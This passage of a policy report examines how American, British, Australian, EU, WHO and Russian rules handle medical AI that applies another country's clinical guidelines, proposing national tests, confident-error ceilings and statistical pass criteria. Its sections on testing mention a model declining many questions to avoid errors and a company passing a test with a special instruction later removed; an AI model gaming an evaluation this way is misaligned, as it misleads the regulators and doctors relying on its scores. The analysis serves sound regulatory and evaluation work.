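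The fourth condition offers some protection, because a doctor in Ohio who can see that a recommendation comes from NICE can discount it. This only works if the software names the guideline, which a fluent medical explanation may not do. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling describe the intended patients and how the developer built and validated the algorithm. A careful buyer could learn from that description which country's cases the developer used.

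The 2026 guidance also lets exempt software give a single recommendation if only one is "clinically appropriate". Frier Levitt explains that the FDA used to expect a list of options, which critics said forced developers to invent choices where guidelines pointed to a single best path. Where national protocols differ, the number of appropriate options depends on whose guideline the developer uses. For the 46-year-old woman with diabetes, American guidance points to a statin, while a British doctor would normally not offer one. The change makes sense for software that only American doctors use. If a company sold the same software abroad, a single recommendation could not show a doctor both the American answer and the local one, as a list might have.

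Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA issued the guidance without seeking public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size. The FDA's commissioner presented the guidance as a way to promote innovation in AI, but it doesn't specifically mention AI. Developers have to work out for themselves how a doctor could review the basis for a language model's advice when the model's explanation may not reflect how it produced that advice.

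### What Britain has agreed to change

Britain is revising its rules more broadly. In September 2025 the MHRA set up an independent commission, chaired by two practising NHS doctors, which gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people. The commission's report, *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (MHRA, 2026), came out on 10 September. The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, according to the *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (MHRA, 2026).

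The commission's main argument is that a single assessment before sale doesn't suit AI. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the commission found AI products may change quickly and "perform differently in different settings". For example, a model might give good advice in Boston and poor advice in Leeds.

The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) describes a recommendation that new AI models first enter the NHS under close supervision, before full authorisation. It compares this to the L-plates that British learner drivers display. The commission also wants continuous monitoring of devices in use, a way for the public to look up a particular device's safety information, and stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA.

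Monitoring could reveal that a model's advice contradicts NICE's guidelines, but only if someone compares the two. A hospital that only counted complaints and injuries would probably miss the problem. The measures the MHRA highlighted when the report came out don't include such a comparison.

The recommendations on risk classes could bring more products under review. HTN reports that many manufacturers declare their own AI software to be Class I, so regulators have a limited understanding of its risks and benefits. The commission thinks some of these products may need more than self-registration. TORTUS, a Class I product that writes up consultations for doctors, was part of the MHRA workshop. Its main regulatory problem was finding where writing notes becomes supporting clinical decisions.

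The rules on software updates also matter because guidelines change. If NICE lowered a treatment threshold, a manufacturer would have to change its software, and a substantial change may require a fresh assessment. Under a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer agrees in advance on the kinds of update it may make, and can then make some of them without a full reassessment. UK device law doesn't yet provide for such plans, though the MHRA's *AI Airlock Post Market Surveillance and PCCPs Simulation Report* supports their use. In Epstein's Australian test, superseded local rules caused more errors than foreign ones, so quick updates might prevent more mistakes than a one-off check for American advice.

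By accepting the recommendations, the government committed itself to more work without yet changing any manufacturer's legal duties. Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026) lists three early steps:

- The MHRA promised draft guidance by December 2026 on managing changes to AI devices.
- In 2027 it will consult on which AI products count as devices and how to classify them, the subject of the commission's first recommendation.
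- The third phase of the AI Airlock will test ways to monitor devices after hospitals start using them. The MHRA opened applications on the day of the response, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026).

A separate British reform could make advice based on foreign protocols more common. Hill Dickinson's *Update to the medical devices regulatory regime* explains that draft regulations would let some devices into Great Britain based on approval in the United States, Canada or Australia. An FDA reviewer has no reason to check whether a product follows NICE guidance, so perhaps nobody would check this under the new route. However, the MHRA will set conditions for eligibility and could use them to ask for British evidence. The route presumably wouldn't help software that the FDA exempts, because it would have no American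 approval to rely on.

### Australia separates the product from the practice

Australia has no separate regime for AI. Its device regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), covers AI software that meets the ordinary legal definition of a medical device. Clayton Utz's *Healthcare software* warns that clinical claims in marketing could make a product a medical device even if its designers never intended it to be one.

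The TGA's February 2026 guidance applies to chatbots that use language models to apply clinical triage protocols to patients, according to Mallesons' *New TGA guidance on the regulation of AI-based software medical devices* (2026). A company that sold such a chatbot as following an Australian protocol would need evidence that the chatbot followed it. In Wong's experiment, Gemini's advice on whether to go to an emergency room changed with the language of the question, which suggests this evidence could be hard to produce for patients who don't write in English.

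*Software and AI compliance and reforms* (2026), a set of TGA slides from July, lists clinical practice and reimbursement among the matters outside the TGA's remit. A tool that only checks subsidy conditions or suggests billing codes may therefore never undergo a device assessment, even though models did worst on drug subsidies and Medicare billing in Epstein's test. Other agencies enforce the subsidy and billing rules, and they mostly pursue the clinician.

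The TGA's 2025 review, which barnoldlaw (2025) reproduces, found that users are often unaware that the software in their clinical workflow contains AI.

### WHO advice and Russia's binding guidelines

In 2024 the World Health Organization published non-binding guidance on large multimodal models, which can process images and other material as well as text. It advises governments to assign a regulator to assess and approve these models for use in health care. It also recommends independent audits after a large-scale release, with results published by type of user, such as by age, race or disability. An audit could follow this advice and still miss regulatory non-alignment, because a model that applied American thresholds to every French patient might treat all of these groups equally.

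Even Russia's legal duty to base care on clinical guidelines doesn't require a software company to show that its product follows them, because the duty falls on the organisation that treats the patient. This gives a hospital a strong reason to ask the company whether its product follows the guidelines, but the hospital could still buy the urology system whose library lists no Russian guidelines.

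### Chatbots that declare no medical purpose

Nearly all the models in the tests described so far are general-purpose. The MHRA's *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023) explains that such models are unlikely to count as medical devices if their developers intend them only for general purposes and make no medical claims. A model that a company adapts or advertises for medical use probably does count.

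The same model can therefore be part of a regulated device in one product and unregulated as a chatbot. If a doctor in Leeds asks a general-purpose chatbot about the woman with diabetes, the answer may influence the doctor as much as a device's would, but nobody has had to assess the chatbot for that use. British device law also doesn't require the manufacturer of a product that isn't a device to monitor it for harm after release.

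The EU has separate rules for general-purpose models. Since August 2025, developers have had to prepare technical documentation, publish a summary of the training data and give information to companies that build on the model. The summary might show broadly where the training text came from. None of these duties involves testing medical answers.

Some medical uses of AI are unregulated even in products made for clinics. HTN reports that the MHRA doesn't regulate AI scribes as devices if they only transcribe or summarise consultations, draft letters, or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review. A draft letter can still contain a treatment threshold, as in the account of the British glaucoma clinic.

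Developers often add a disclaimer that a product isn't for diagnosis. According to Bristows' *New MHRA guidance on regulation of ambient voice technology AI scribes*, the MHRA said in July 2026 guidance on scribes that such disclaimers are inadequate where a manufacturer could reduce the risk through design. Delegates at the MHRA workshop felt that a product's function and risk should decide whether it counts as a medical device, whatever the manufacturer says it intends.

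The delegates also thought that "You have this disease" probably makes a product a device, while "You may have this disease" doesn't, because it leaves the decision to the user. This distinction works poorly for national protocols, since a German patient who reads that she may not need osteoporosis treatment yet could put off seeing a doctor just as long as one who reads that she doesn't need it.

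American lawyers and developers disagree about which health tools the FDA regulates. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which can use health records that people upload. In its marketing, OpenAI says the product is not a diagnostic or symptom-screening tool. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) argues that such statements aren't enough to avoid FDA regulation. This is a legal argument, not a ruling. The FDA's exemption for decision-support software wouldn't settle the question, because it covers only software for health professionals.

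Stricter rules for devices could also push people towards unregulated chatbots. The workshop delegates worried that if a regulated product refused questions outside its intended purpose, users would turn to a general-purpose model instead. They recommended that unregulated models stop giving medical advice, which the MHRA hasn't adopted as policy. The drawback is that a patient in the middle of the night may have no other source of advice.

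### Effects on approval, purchase and payment

There is no documented case of a regulator refusing or withdrawing an AI product because it followed another country's guidelines. This is only weak evidence that the problem is rare, because regulators don't routinely check for it and companies seldom publicise failed applications.

The closest documented event is the delay of ChatGPT Health in the UK and EU. In *ChatGPT Health likely to be regulated as 'medical device' in the UK*, Pye (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed in January 2026 that the product would not be available there until the company had worked through additional compliance measures. National and European rules can therefore delay a major health product, but nothing in OpenAI's explanation concerned clinical guidelines.

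Other effects are predictions. A manufacturer that had tested its product only against American guidelines might lose months if a European assessor asked for evidence from European practice. This delay would be most likely if the company claimed to follow a national guideline, because the assessor would have a specific claim to check. Companies could respond by making vaguer claims, which would speed up approval but leave doctors with less information.

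Hospitals could be stricter than regulators. A hospital in Lille knows which scanner its stroke team uses, and it can refuse to buy an assistant that recommends the other one, even though France can't ban the product. In Britain, the commission wants contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers to set out each side's risk controls and regulatory commitments. A hospital could use such a contract to decide who updates the software's guidelines. Smaller practices have less bargaining power and, according to Epstein, they often don't know which model they are buying.

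Payment rules can take national practice into account more directly. Germany's public health insurers pay for health apps that a federal agency has approved. A company has to show that its app benefits patients, and the rules count aligning treatment with guidelines as one kind of benefit. They also expect studies from Germany, or proof that foreign results apply to German care. The company behind an app built on American osteoporosis thresholds would probably struggle to show that kind of benefit, though the app could still qualify by improving patients' health in some other way. The scheme covers apps that patients use, alone or with a clinician, so it doesn't cover an assistant that only doctors use.

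## What could regulators require?

A regulator could combine several requirements to get medical AI to follow national protocols. Epstein proposes a minimum standard for models on Australian rules. Britain's commission on AI in healthcare recommends monitoring and better incident reporting. *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market* (Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert, 2025) collects proposals for AI health applications in general. Only Epstein's proposal is specifically about national rules, so applying the others to conflicts between guidelines takes some inference.

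| Requirement | Already proposed in print | Inferred from the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Declare what the product follows | A clear purpose and limits | Naming the country and guideline edition |
| Pass a local test | A minimum score on local rules | Marking divergent cases separately |
| Limit confident errors | A maximum rate on local rules | Stricter limits for dangerous errors |
| Name the protocol in each answer | References to guidelines | Flagging conflicts between guidelines |
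| Retest after changes | Retesting models as rules change | Tying approval to an exact model version |
| Report incidents | Wider reporting and public access | Recording whose guideline the answer followed |

### Declaring a country and a guideline

Regulators could require manufacturers to state, for each country where they sell a product, which guidelines it follows and in which edition. The Russian urology system would then carry a notice that its library contains no Russian national guidelines, and a hospital in Moscow could decide whether that mattered. Companies would have to do little beyond keeping the list up to date.

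Some buyers already want this kind of information. In the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare Call for Evidence* (2026), which summarises 761 responses, healthcare providers asked for more transparency when they buy AI systems. Epstein suggests that practices ask vendors which model a product contains, where its rules come from and whether they are up to date.

A company could get around the requirement by declaring that it follows "international guidelines". It could also list the German osteoporosis guideline because its library contains a copy, even if the model rarely uses it. A declaration would expose products that nobody had adapted to the country, but finding out whether an adaptation works requires a test.

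### A test weighted towards divergent cases

A test built from ordinary medical questions would contain few divergent cases. If 5% of 350 questions were divergent, there would be about 18 of them, and a model that gave the foreign answer to half would lose only nine marks. A regulator would need to include many more divergent cases than doctors normally meet and set a separate pass mark for them. The test should also cover rules that changed recently, since outdated Australian rules caused more errors in Epstein's test than foreign rules did.

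Finding the cases takes the most work. Google's software found 731 differences between paired editions of *BMJ Best Practice*, but most countries have no such pair, and local clinicians would still have to check the results.

A company could cheat on the test by submitting its product with a special instruction to follow local rules, then selling it without that instruction. Testers should therefore use the product as customers receive it.

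For a few rules, an average score is the wrong measure. A French regulator could require any product that advises on brain death to always mention the legally required confirmatory test. It could publish a short list of such rules, because a company that taught its product the whole list would be doing what the regulator wanted. Testers would only need to vary the patients so that the company couldn't store answers to particular questions.

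### A ceiling on confident errors

In Epstein's test, a model answers correctly, declines, or makes a confident error. The shares of these three outcomes add up to 100%, so requiring at least 90% accuracy already limits confident errors to 10%. A separate limit on confident errors makes a difference only if it is below 10%.

If a regulator required at least 80% accuracy and at most 10% confident errors, only two of the 28 models would pass on their measured scores: GPT-6 Astra Pro and GPT-6 Astra. Claude Opus 5.5 would fail because, although it answered 86.1% of questions correctly, it was confidently wrong on 12.4%. It could pass if it declined some of the questions it gets wrong.

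A ceiling on confident errors is easy to game on its own, because a model that declines every question makes no errors. Claude Haiku 5.5 declined 20.4% of the questions and answered only 54.7% correctly, yet it made fewer confident errors than ten models that were more accurate. It ran through a different service from most of the others, which may explain some of its declines. Requiring a minimum accuracy as well would prevent the most extreme cases. But when a product often declines, doctors go elsewhere for an answer, perhaps to an unregulated chatbot.

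A wrong billing code also counts as much toward the ceiling as a wrong dose. Epstein has not rated how much harm each error could do, and a regulator would probably want a much lower limit for dosing errors than for billing errors.

### Naming the protocol in every answer

Freyer and colleagues recommend that AI health applications refer to sources such as clinical guidelines. A regulator could go further and require them to state the guideline's country and edition, and to display a warning when another major guideline would lead to different treatment. A doctor in Leeds would then see whether a statin recommendation came from American guidance.

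Clinicians would start to ignore the warnings if there were too many. In the Kenyan trial, they ignored nearly a quarter of the red alerts that physicians reviewed. Software should probably warn about a conflict only when the conflict would change what the doctor does for that patient.

A citation can also be wrong. Models are poor at naming guidelines, and they sometimes use British terms while applying American thresholds. It would be safer if the software displayed the passage it gave the model and an ordinary program checked the wording against the official document. Epstein's software checked his answer key this way, but it accepted the outdated rule on rheumatic fever because the sentence was still in the old review. The program would also have to check that the document was current.

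### Retesting after a change

Guidelines change too quickly for a single test before sale to be enough. Bergamaschi and colleagues used 354 US topics from *BMJ Best Practice*. The publisher revised 283 of them within nine months, and about 40% of the 354 had clinically important changes.

Rerunning a test is fairly cheap. Epstein collected nearly 8,000 answers from 28 models without outside funding. Keeping the answer keys correct is harder because somebody has to notice each change in the rules and rewrite the questions it affects.

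The model can also change without the buyer knowing. A company could pass the test with an expensive model and later switch to a cheaper one. Even the same model may behave differently when another company hosts it, for example if the host compresses it to save memory. An approval should therefore name the exact version and host, and the manufacturer should have to report any change. This could slow useful updates, so the British commission wants the MHRA to be able to authorise planned changes in advance, HTN reports.

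Regulators would also have to allow for chance when they compare results. When Epstein ran one model twice on the same questions, 2.8% of the results differed, so a fall of one or two points after an update might be due to chance.

### Reporting incidents after release

The commission wants manufacturers to report regularly on how their products perform, and it recommends fines for companies that break the rules. It also wants to improve the Yellow Card scheme, through which people in Britain report problems with medicines and devices. Mohamed Naleer and Mohamed Naleer propose that doctors report suspected language-model errors through existing incident systems and mark AI-assisted text in the patient's record. Those marks would help investigators find other patients who received the same advice.

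Incident reports would catch some sudden failures, such as a dangerous dose, but would rarely catch advice that slightly raises a patient's risk of a fracture ten years later. Asking on the form which country's guideline the answer followed would help only if the doctor knew. Simply counting reports could also reward companies that discourage reporting.

Hospitals could instead take a random sample of stored answers on subjects where guidelines are known to differ, and ask a local clinician to compare them with the national protocol. Mohamed Naleer and Mohamed Naleer want hospitals to audit answers against clinical standards before they adopt a model, and the same method would work after adoption. This would require clinicians' time and access to confidential records, but it could reveal advice based on foreign guidelines before anyone was hurt.

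### The model as an ingredient

Epstein proposes a local test for the model inside a product. He argues that clinical software already uses models and is unlikely to stop, so regulators should treat the model as an "ingredient" and require it to meet its own safety standard. The standard might set a minimum accuracy on Australian rules and a maximum rate of confident errors. Companies could use any model that met it.

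The analogy comes from listed medicines, Australia's category for low-risk products such as vitamins, minerals and herbal remedies. These may contain only ingredients that the TGA has assessed as low risk. Companies may use each ingredient only for the purposes given beside it in the list of permitted ingredients, and the ingredient must meet any further requirements set out there (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025).

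Regulators could restrict models by purpose in the same way, though Epstein doesn't go into this. GPT-6 Astra Pro scored 79.2% on drug subsidies and at least 92.3% in each of the other four subjects. A regulator might permit it in software that advises on vaccinations but not in software that checks subsidy conditions.

The analogy also shows the danger of checking only the ingredients. The TGA does not evaluate listed medicines for safety, quality and efficacy before they go on sale. Companies certify that their products comply, and the TGA reviews some of them later. *New study suggests only 2% of Listed Medicines added to the TGA*, from Australia's college of physicians (RACP), reports that few of these medicines had been reviewed for whether they work. So little review may be tolerable for vitamin tablets, but software that recommends treatment can do much more harm.

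Epstein accepts this point and wants the standard used alongside evaluation of the whole product. His results support this. Supplying the relevant rule changed a model's score by up to 36 percentage points, and all 28 models scored at least 90% when given the rule, on the questions he could compare. A strict standard for unaided models could therefore exclude a cheap model that works well with a reliable guideline library. It could also admit a strong model into a product that supplies the wrong country's guideline, which in Google's test was worse than supplying none.

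Epstein also sets three conditions. Independent clinicians must review the answer keys, an organisation must hold the secret questions and retest models as the rules change, and the threshold must be fixed before anyone knows the results. AusClinBench doesn't yet meet these conditions. Epstein plans to have two general practitioners review the keys. He raised his threshold from 90% to 95% in September 2026, after seeing results, because he considers an error rate of one in ten too high for rules that decide a subsidy, a bill or a vaccine. He describes the 95% figure as his own judgment.

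Epstein declares a competing interest. He founded and directs The Long Game Project, a consultancy that runs scenario exercises and wargames. It could offer advice on clinical AI assurance and might gain business from the test's publicity. He also planned to continue the project if the leading model failed, and raising the threshold made failure more likely. He reports no outside funding and no financial ties to the models' developers apart from paying for access. A program marks the answers, which limits bias, but outsiders can't inspect the 112 secret questions.

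### Does 127 out of 137 meet a 95% standard?

GPT-6 Astra Pro got 127 of the 137 scored questions right, or 92.7%. The regulator wants to know the model's true accuracy, meaning the share it would get right on an unlimited number of such questions. That could still be 95% or higher, the level the standard requires, because another 137 questions of the same kind could have produced a higher or lower score.

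Epstein uses the Wilson interval, a method from 1927, to estimate the range in which the true accuracy could plausibly lie. The interval contains every possible accuracy that is reasonably compatible with the observed score. If p is a possible true accuracy, s the observed score and n the number of questions, then p is in the 95% interval when:

|s − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The square root gives the typical size of chance variation in the score, and 1.96 is the multiple that makes this a 95% interval.

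A model with a true accuracy of 95% would get about 130 of 137 questions right on average, with typical variation of about 2.6 questions. GPT-6 Astra Pro got 127 right, roughly three below that average, or 1.2 times the typical variation. That shortfall could easily happen by chance, so its true accuracy could still be 95%. Repeating the calculation for every other possible true accuracy gives an interval from 87.1% to 96.0%.

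A simpler method adds the same margin to each side of the observed score. It works badly near 100%. For 136 correct answers out of 137, it would give an upper limit of 100.7%, which is impossible. The upper limit from Wilson's method never exceeds 100%.

Under Epstein's rule, a model fails if its whole interval lies below 95%, passes if the whole interval lies above 95%, and otherwise must answer more questions. The table shows how limited the scope is for a pass or fail verdict.

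| Correct out of 137 | Wilson interval | Verdict at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | 85.3% to 94.9% | Fails |
| 126 | 86.2% to 95.5% | Undecided |
| 127 | 87.1% to 96.0% | Undecided |
| 135 | 94.8% to 99.6% | Undecided |
| 136 | 96.0% to 99.9% | Passes |

Going back to the original 90% threshold wouldn't help, because the interval crosses that too.

Epstein estimates that a verdict of failure would take about 350 questions if the model kept scoring 92.7%. This follows from the formula. The score is 2.3 points below the standard, so the margin of error has to shrink to less than 2.3 points:

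n > 1.96² × 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.023² ≈ 345

Even with 350 questions, chance would strongly affect the result. A model whose true accuracy was 92.7% would score slightly higher than that about half the time, and the test would often end without a verdict. It would need roughly 790 questions for a four-in-five chance of a clear result. The regulator would have to fix the number of questions in advance, because if it kept adding questions until a verdict appeared, each extra look at the results would be another chance to reach one by luck.

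Wrong answer keys could also change the verdict. If one of GPT-6 Astra Pro's 127 answers marked correct had matched a faulty key, correcting that key would lower the score to 126, and the verdict would remain undecided. Correcting two such keys would lower the score to 125, and the model would fail. Epstein has already corrected at least two of his keys, before any independent review. When he corrected the one on rheumatic fever, his estimate of how many questions were needed rose from about 205 to about 350.

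Adding questions to a test reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't reduce the share of faulty answer keys. If 1.4% of the keys were wrong, a 350-question test would contain about five faulty keys, which could shift a score by up to 1.4 points. When a model is only 2.3 points from the standard, checking the keys could matter as much as writing new questions.

### Who should write and keep the questions?

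The organisations that write a country's guidelines know best when a rule has changed and what it means, so they could write the answer keys, with specialists checking the details. Epstein suggests adding a pharmacist for the subsidy questions and a billing specialist for the Medicare ones. A separate body, such as the device regulator or a public laboratory, could hold the questions and run the tests. This division of roles is an inference, but it would stop any one organisation from both writing the rules and deciding which companies pass.

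Keeping questions secret is difficult because testers have to send them to the model, which often runs on its developer's computers. Epstein refused permission for data collection on his main service, but the one he used for three Claude models in October didn't give him that option. He sent all 112 secret questions through that second service, and he can't guarantee that the developer won't train on them. A regulator could make confidentiality a condition of approval, or run the model on computers that the developer can't monitor.

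Epstein suggests two further safeguards. A unique string of text in the public questions would help reveal whether a later model had trained on them. Publishing a digital fingerprint of the secret questions would let others check for contamination later without seeing them now.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct, since a company can't challenge a faulty answer key it isn't allowed to see. The testing body could replace some questions each year and publish the retired ones with their answers. Companies and doctors could then point out errors, and training on the published questions would do less damage to the next test.

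### How smaller and poorer countries could share the work

A country with few specialists may be unable to maintain several hundred questions. It could share patient cases with other countries and write only the answers. For example, every country that has a rule about statins could use the same case of a 46-year-old woman with diabetes, each with its own answer key. Neighbouring countries that follow the same guideline could also share the answer key.

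Suppose ten countries each wanted 1,000 general medical questions and 350 about local rules. They would have to write and check 13,500 questions if they worked separately, but only 4,500 if they shared the general ones. An international organisation could maintain the software and the general questions, and each country's clinicians would remain responsible for the local answers.

Automation could reduce the work further. Bergamaschi and colleagues produced 32,621 test cases from the US edition of *BMJ Best Practice*, and they suggest that their method would work with other collections of guidelines. But the method needs software-readable guidance. Local clinicians would have to check that the cases suit the drugs and tests available, and people who speak the patients' languages would have to check the wording. The small models in the Nigerian study gave far worse answers in Hausa than in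 English, so passing the tests in English would not have been enough.

### Would national tests split the market?

One objection to requiring a separate test for each country is that it would make medical AI slower and more expensive to launch. Large companies could afford dozens of tests more easily than small companies could. Some companies might not launch in a country as small as Cyprus, and patients there would go without a tool that might have helped them even if it occasionally recommended treatment based on another country's protocol.

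Freyer and colleagues describe critics who already think device rules raise costs, slow progress too much and put developers at a disadvantage against competitors in less regulated countries. Industry organisations made similar points to the MHRA, and respondents also complained of duplicated and fragmented oversight. Delay can also harm patients. If an assistant reduces errors as much as the one in Penda's Kenyan clinics appeared to in its first large study, clinicians who have to wait for it will make mistakes it could have prevented.

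Stricter tests might also burden only the companies that follow the rules. Freyer and colleagues examined Health Tracker: BP Monitor, a Hong Kong company's app with an estimated five million downloads and a chatbot called AI Doctor. When they described chest pain and breathlessness after a long flight, the chatbot suggested jet lag and missed the possibility of a blood clot in the lungs. None of the language-model health apps they identified was approved as a medical device in the EU or the United States. A national test would not affect such apps unless regulators or app stores removed those that hadn't taken it.

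One reply is that national guidelines have already split the market. An assistant built on American osteoporosis thresholds gives some German patients the wrong advice whether or not Germany tests it. But proving that a product fits each country would still add a new cost, so the tests should be as small as possible.

Countries could accept one shared evaluation and add a short national test. The shared evaluation would cover what is the same everywhere, such as recognising an emergency or avoiding a dangerous drug combination. The national test would cover only the cases where national protocols differ and local rules on matters such as subsidies. The American, Canadian and British regulators have set some precedent for cooperation by jointly publishing principles for machine learning in medical devices. In the EU, the national test would probably have to come from EU law or from hospitals'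 purchasing conditions, because member states can't block a compliant device on their own.

The national test needn't delay every launch either. The British commission recommends staged approval, under which a hospital could use a product under close supervision while testers finished the local part of the test. Regulators could also exempt software that gives no advice. Epstein points out that a transcription tool is subject to these rules only when it suggests a billing item or a prescription.

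A regulator could begin by publishing each product's score on divergent cases without setting a pass mark. Current tests are too small to support pass-or-fail verdicts, but a hospital could still use the scores to choose the product that best fits its own protocols. Where no national test exists, the product could carry a label saying that nobody has checked it against that country's guidelines. A clinic in Cyprus could still use the product, knowing it had to check the local rules itself.
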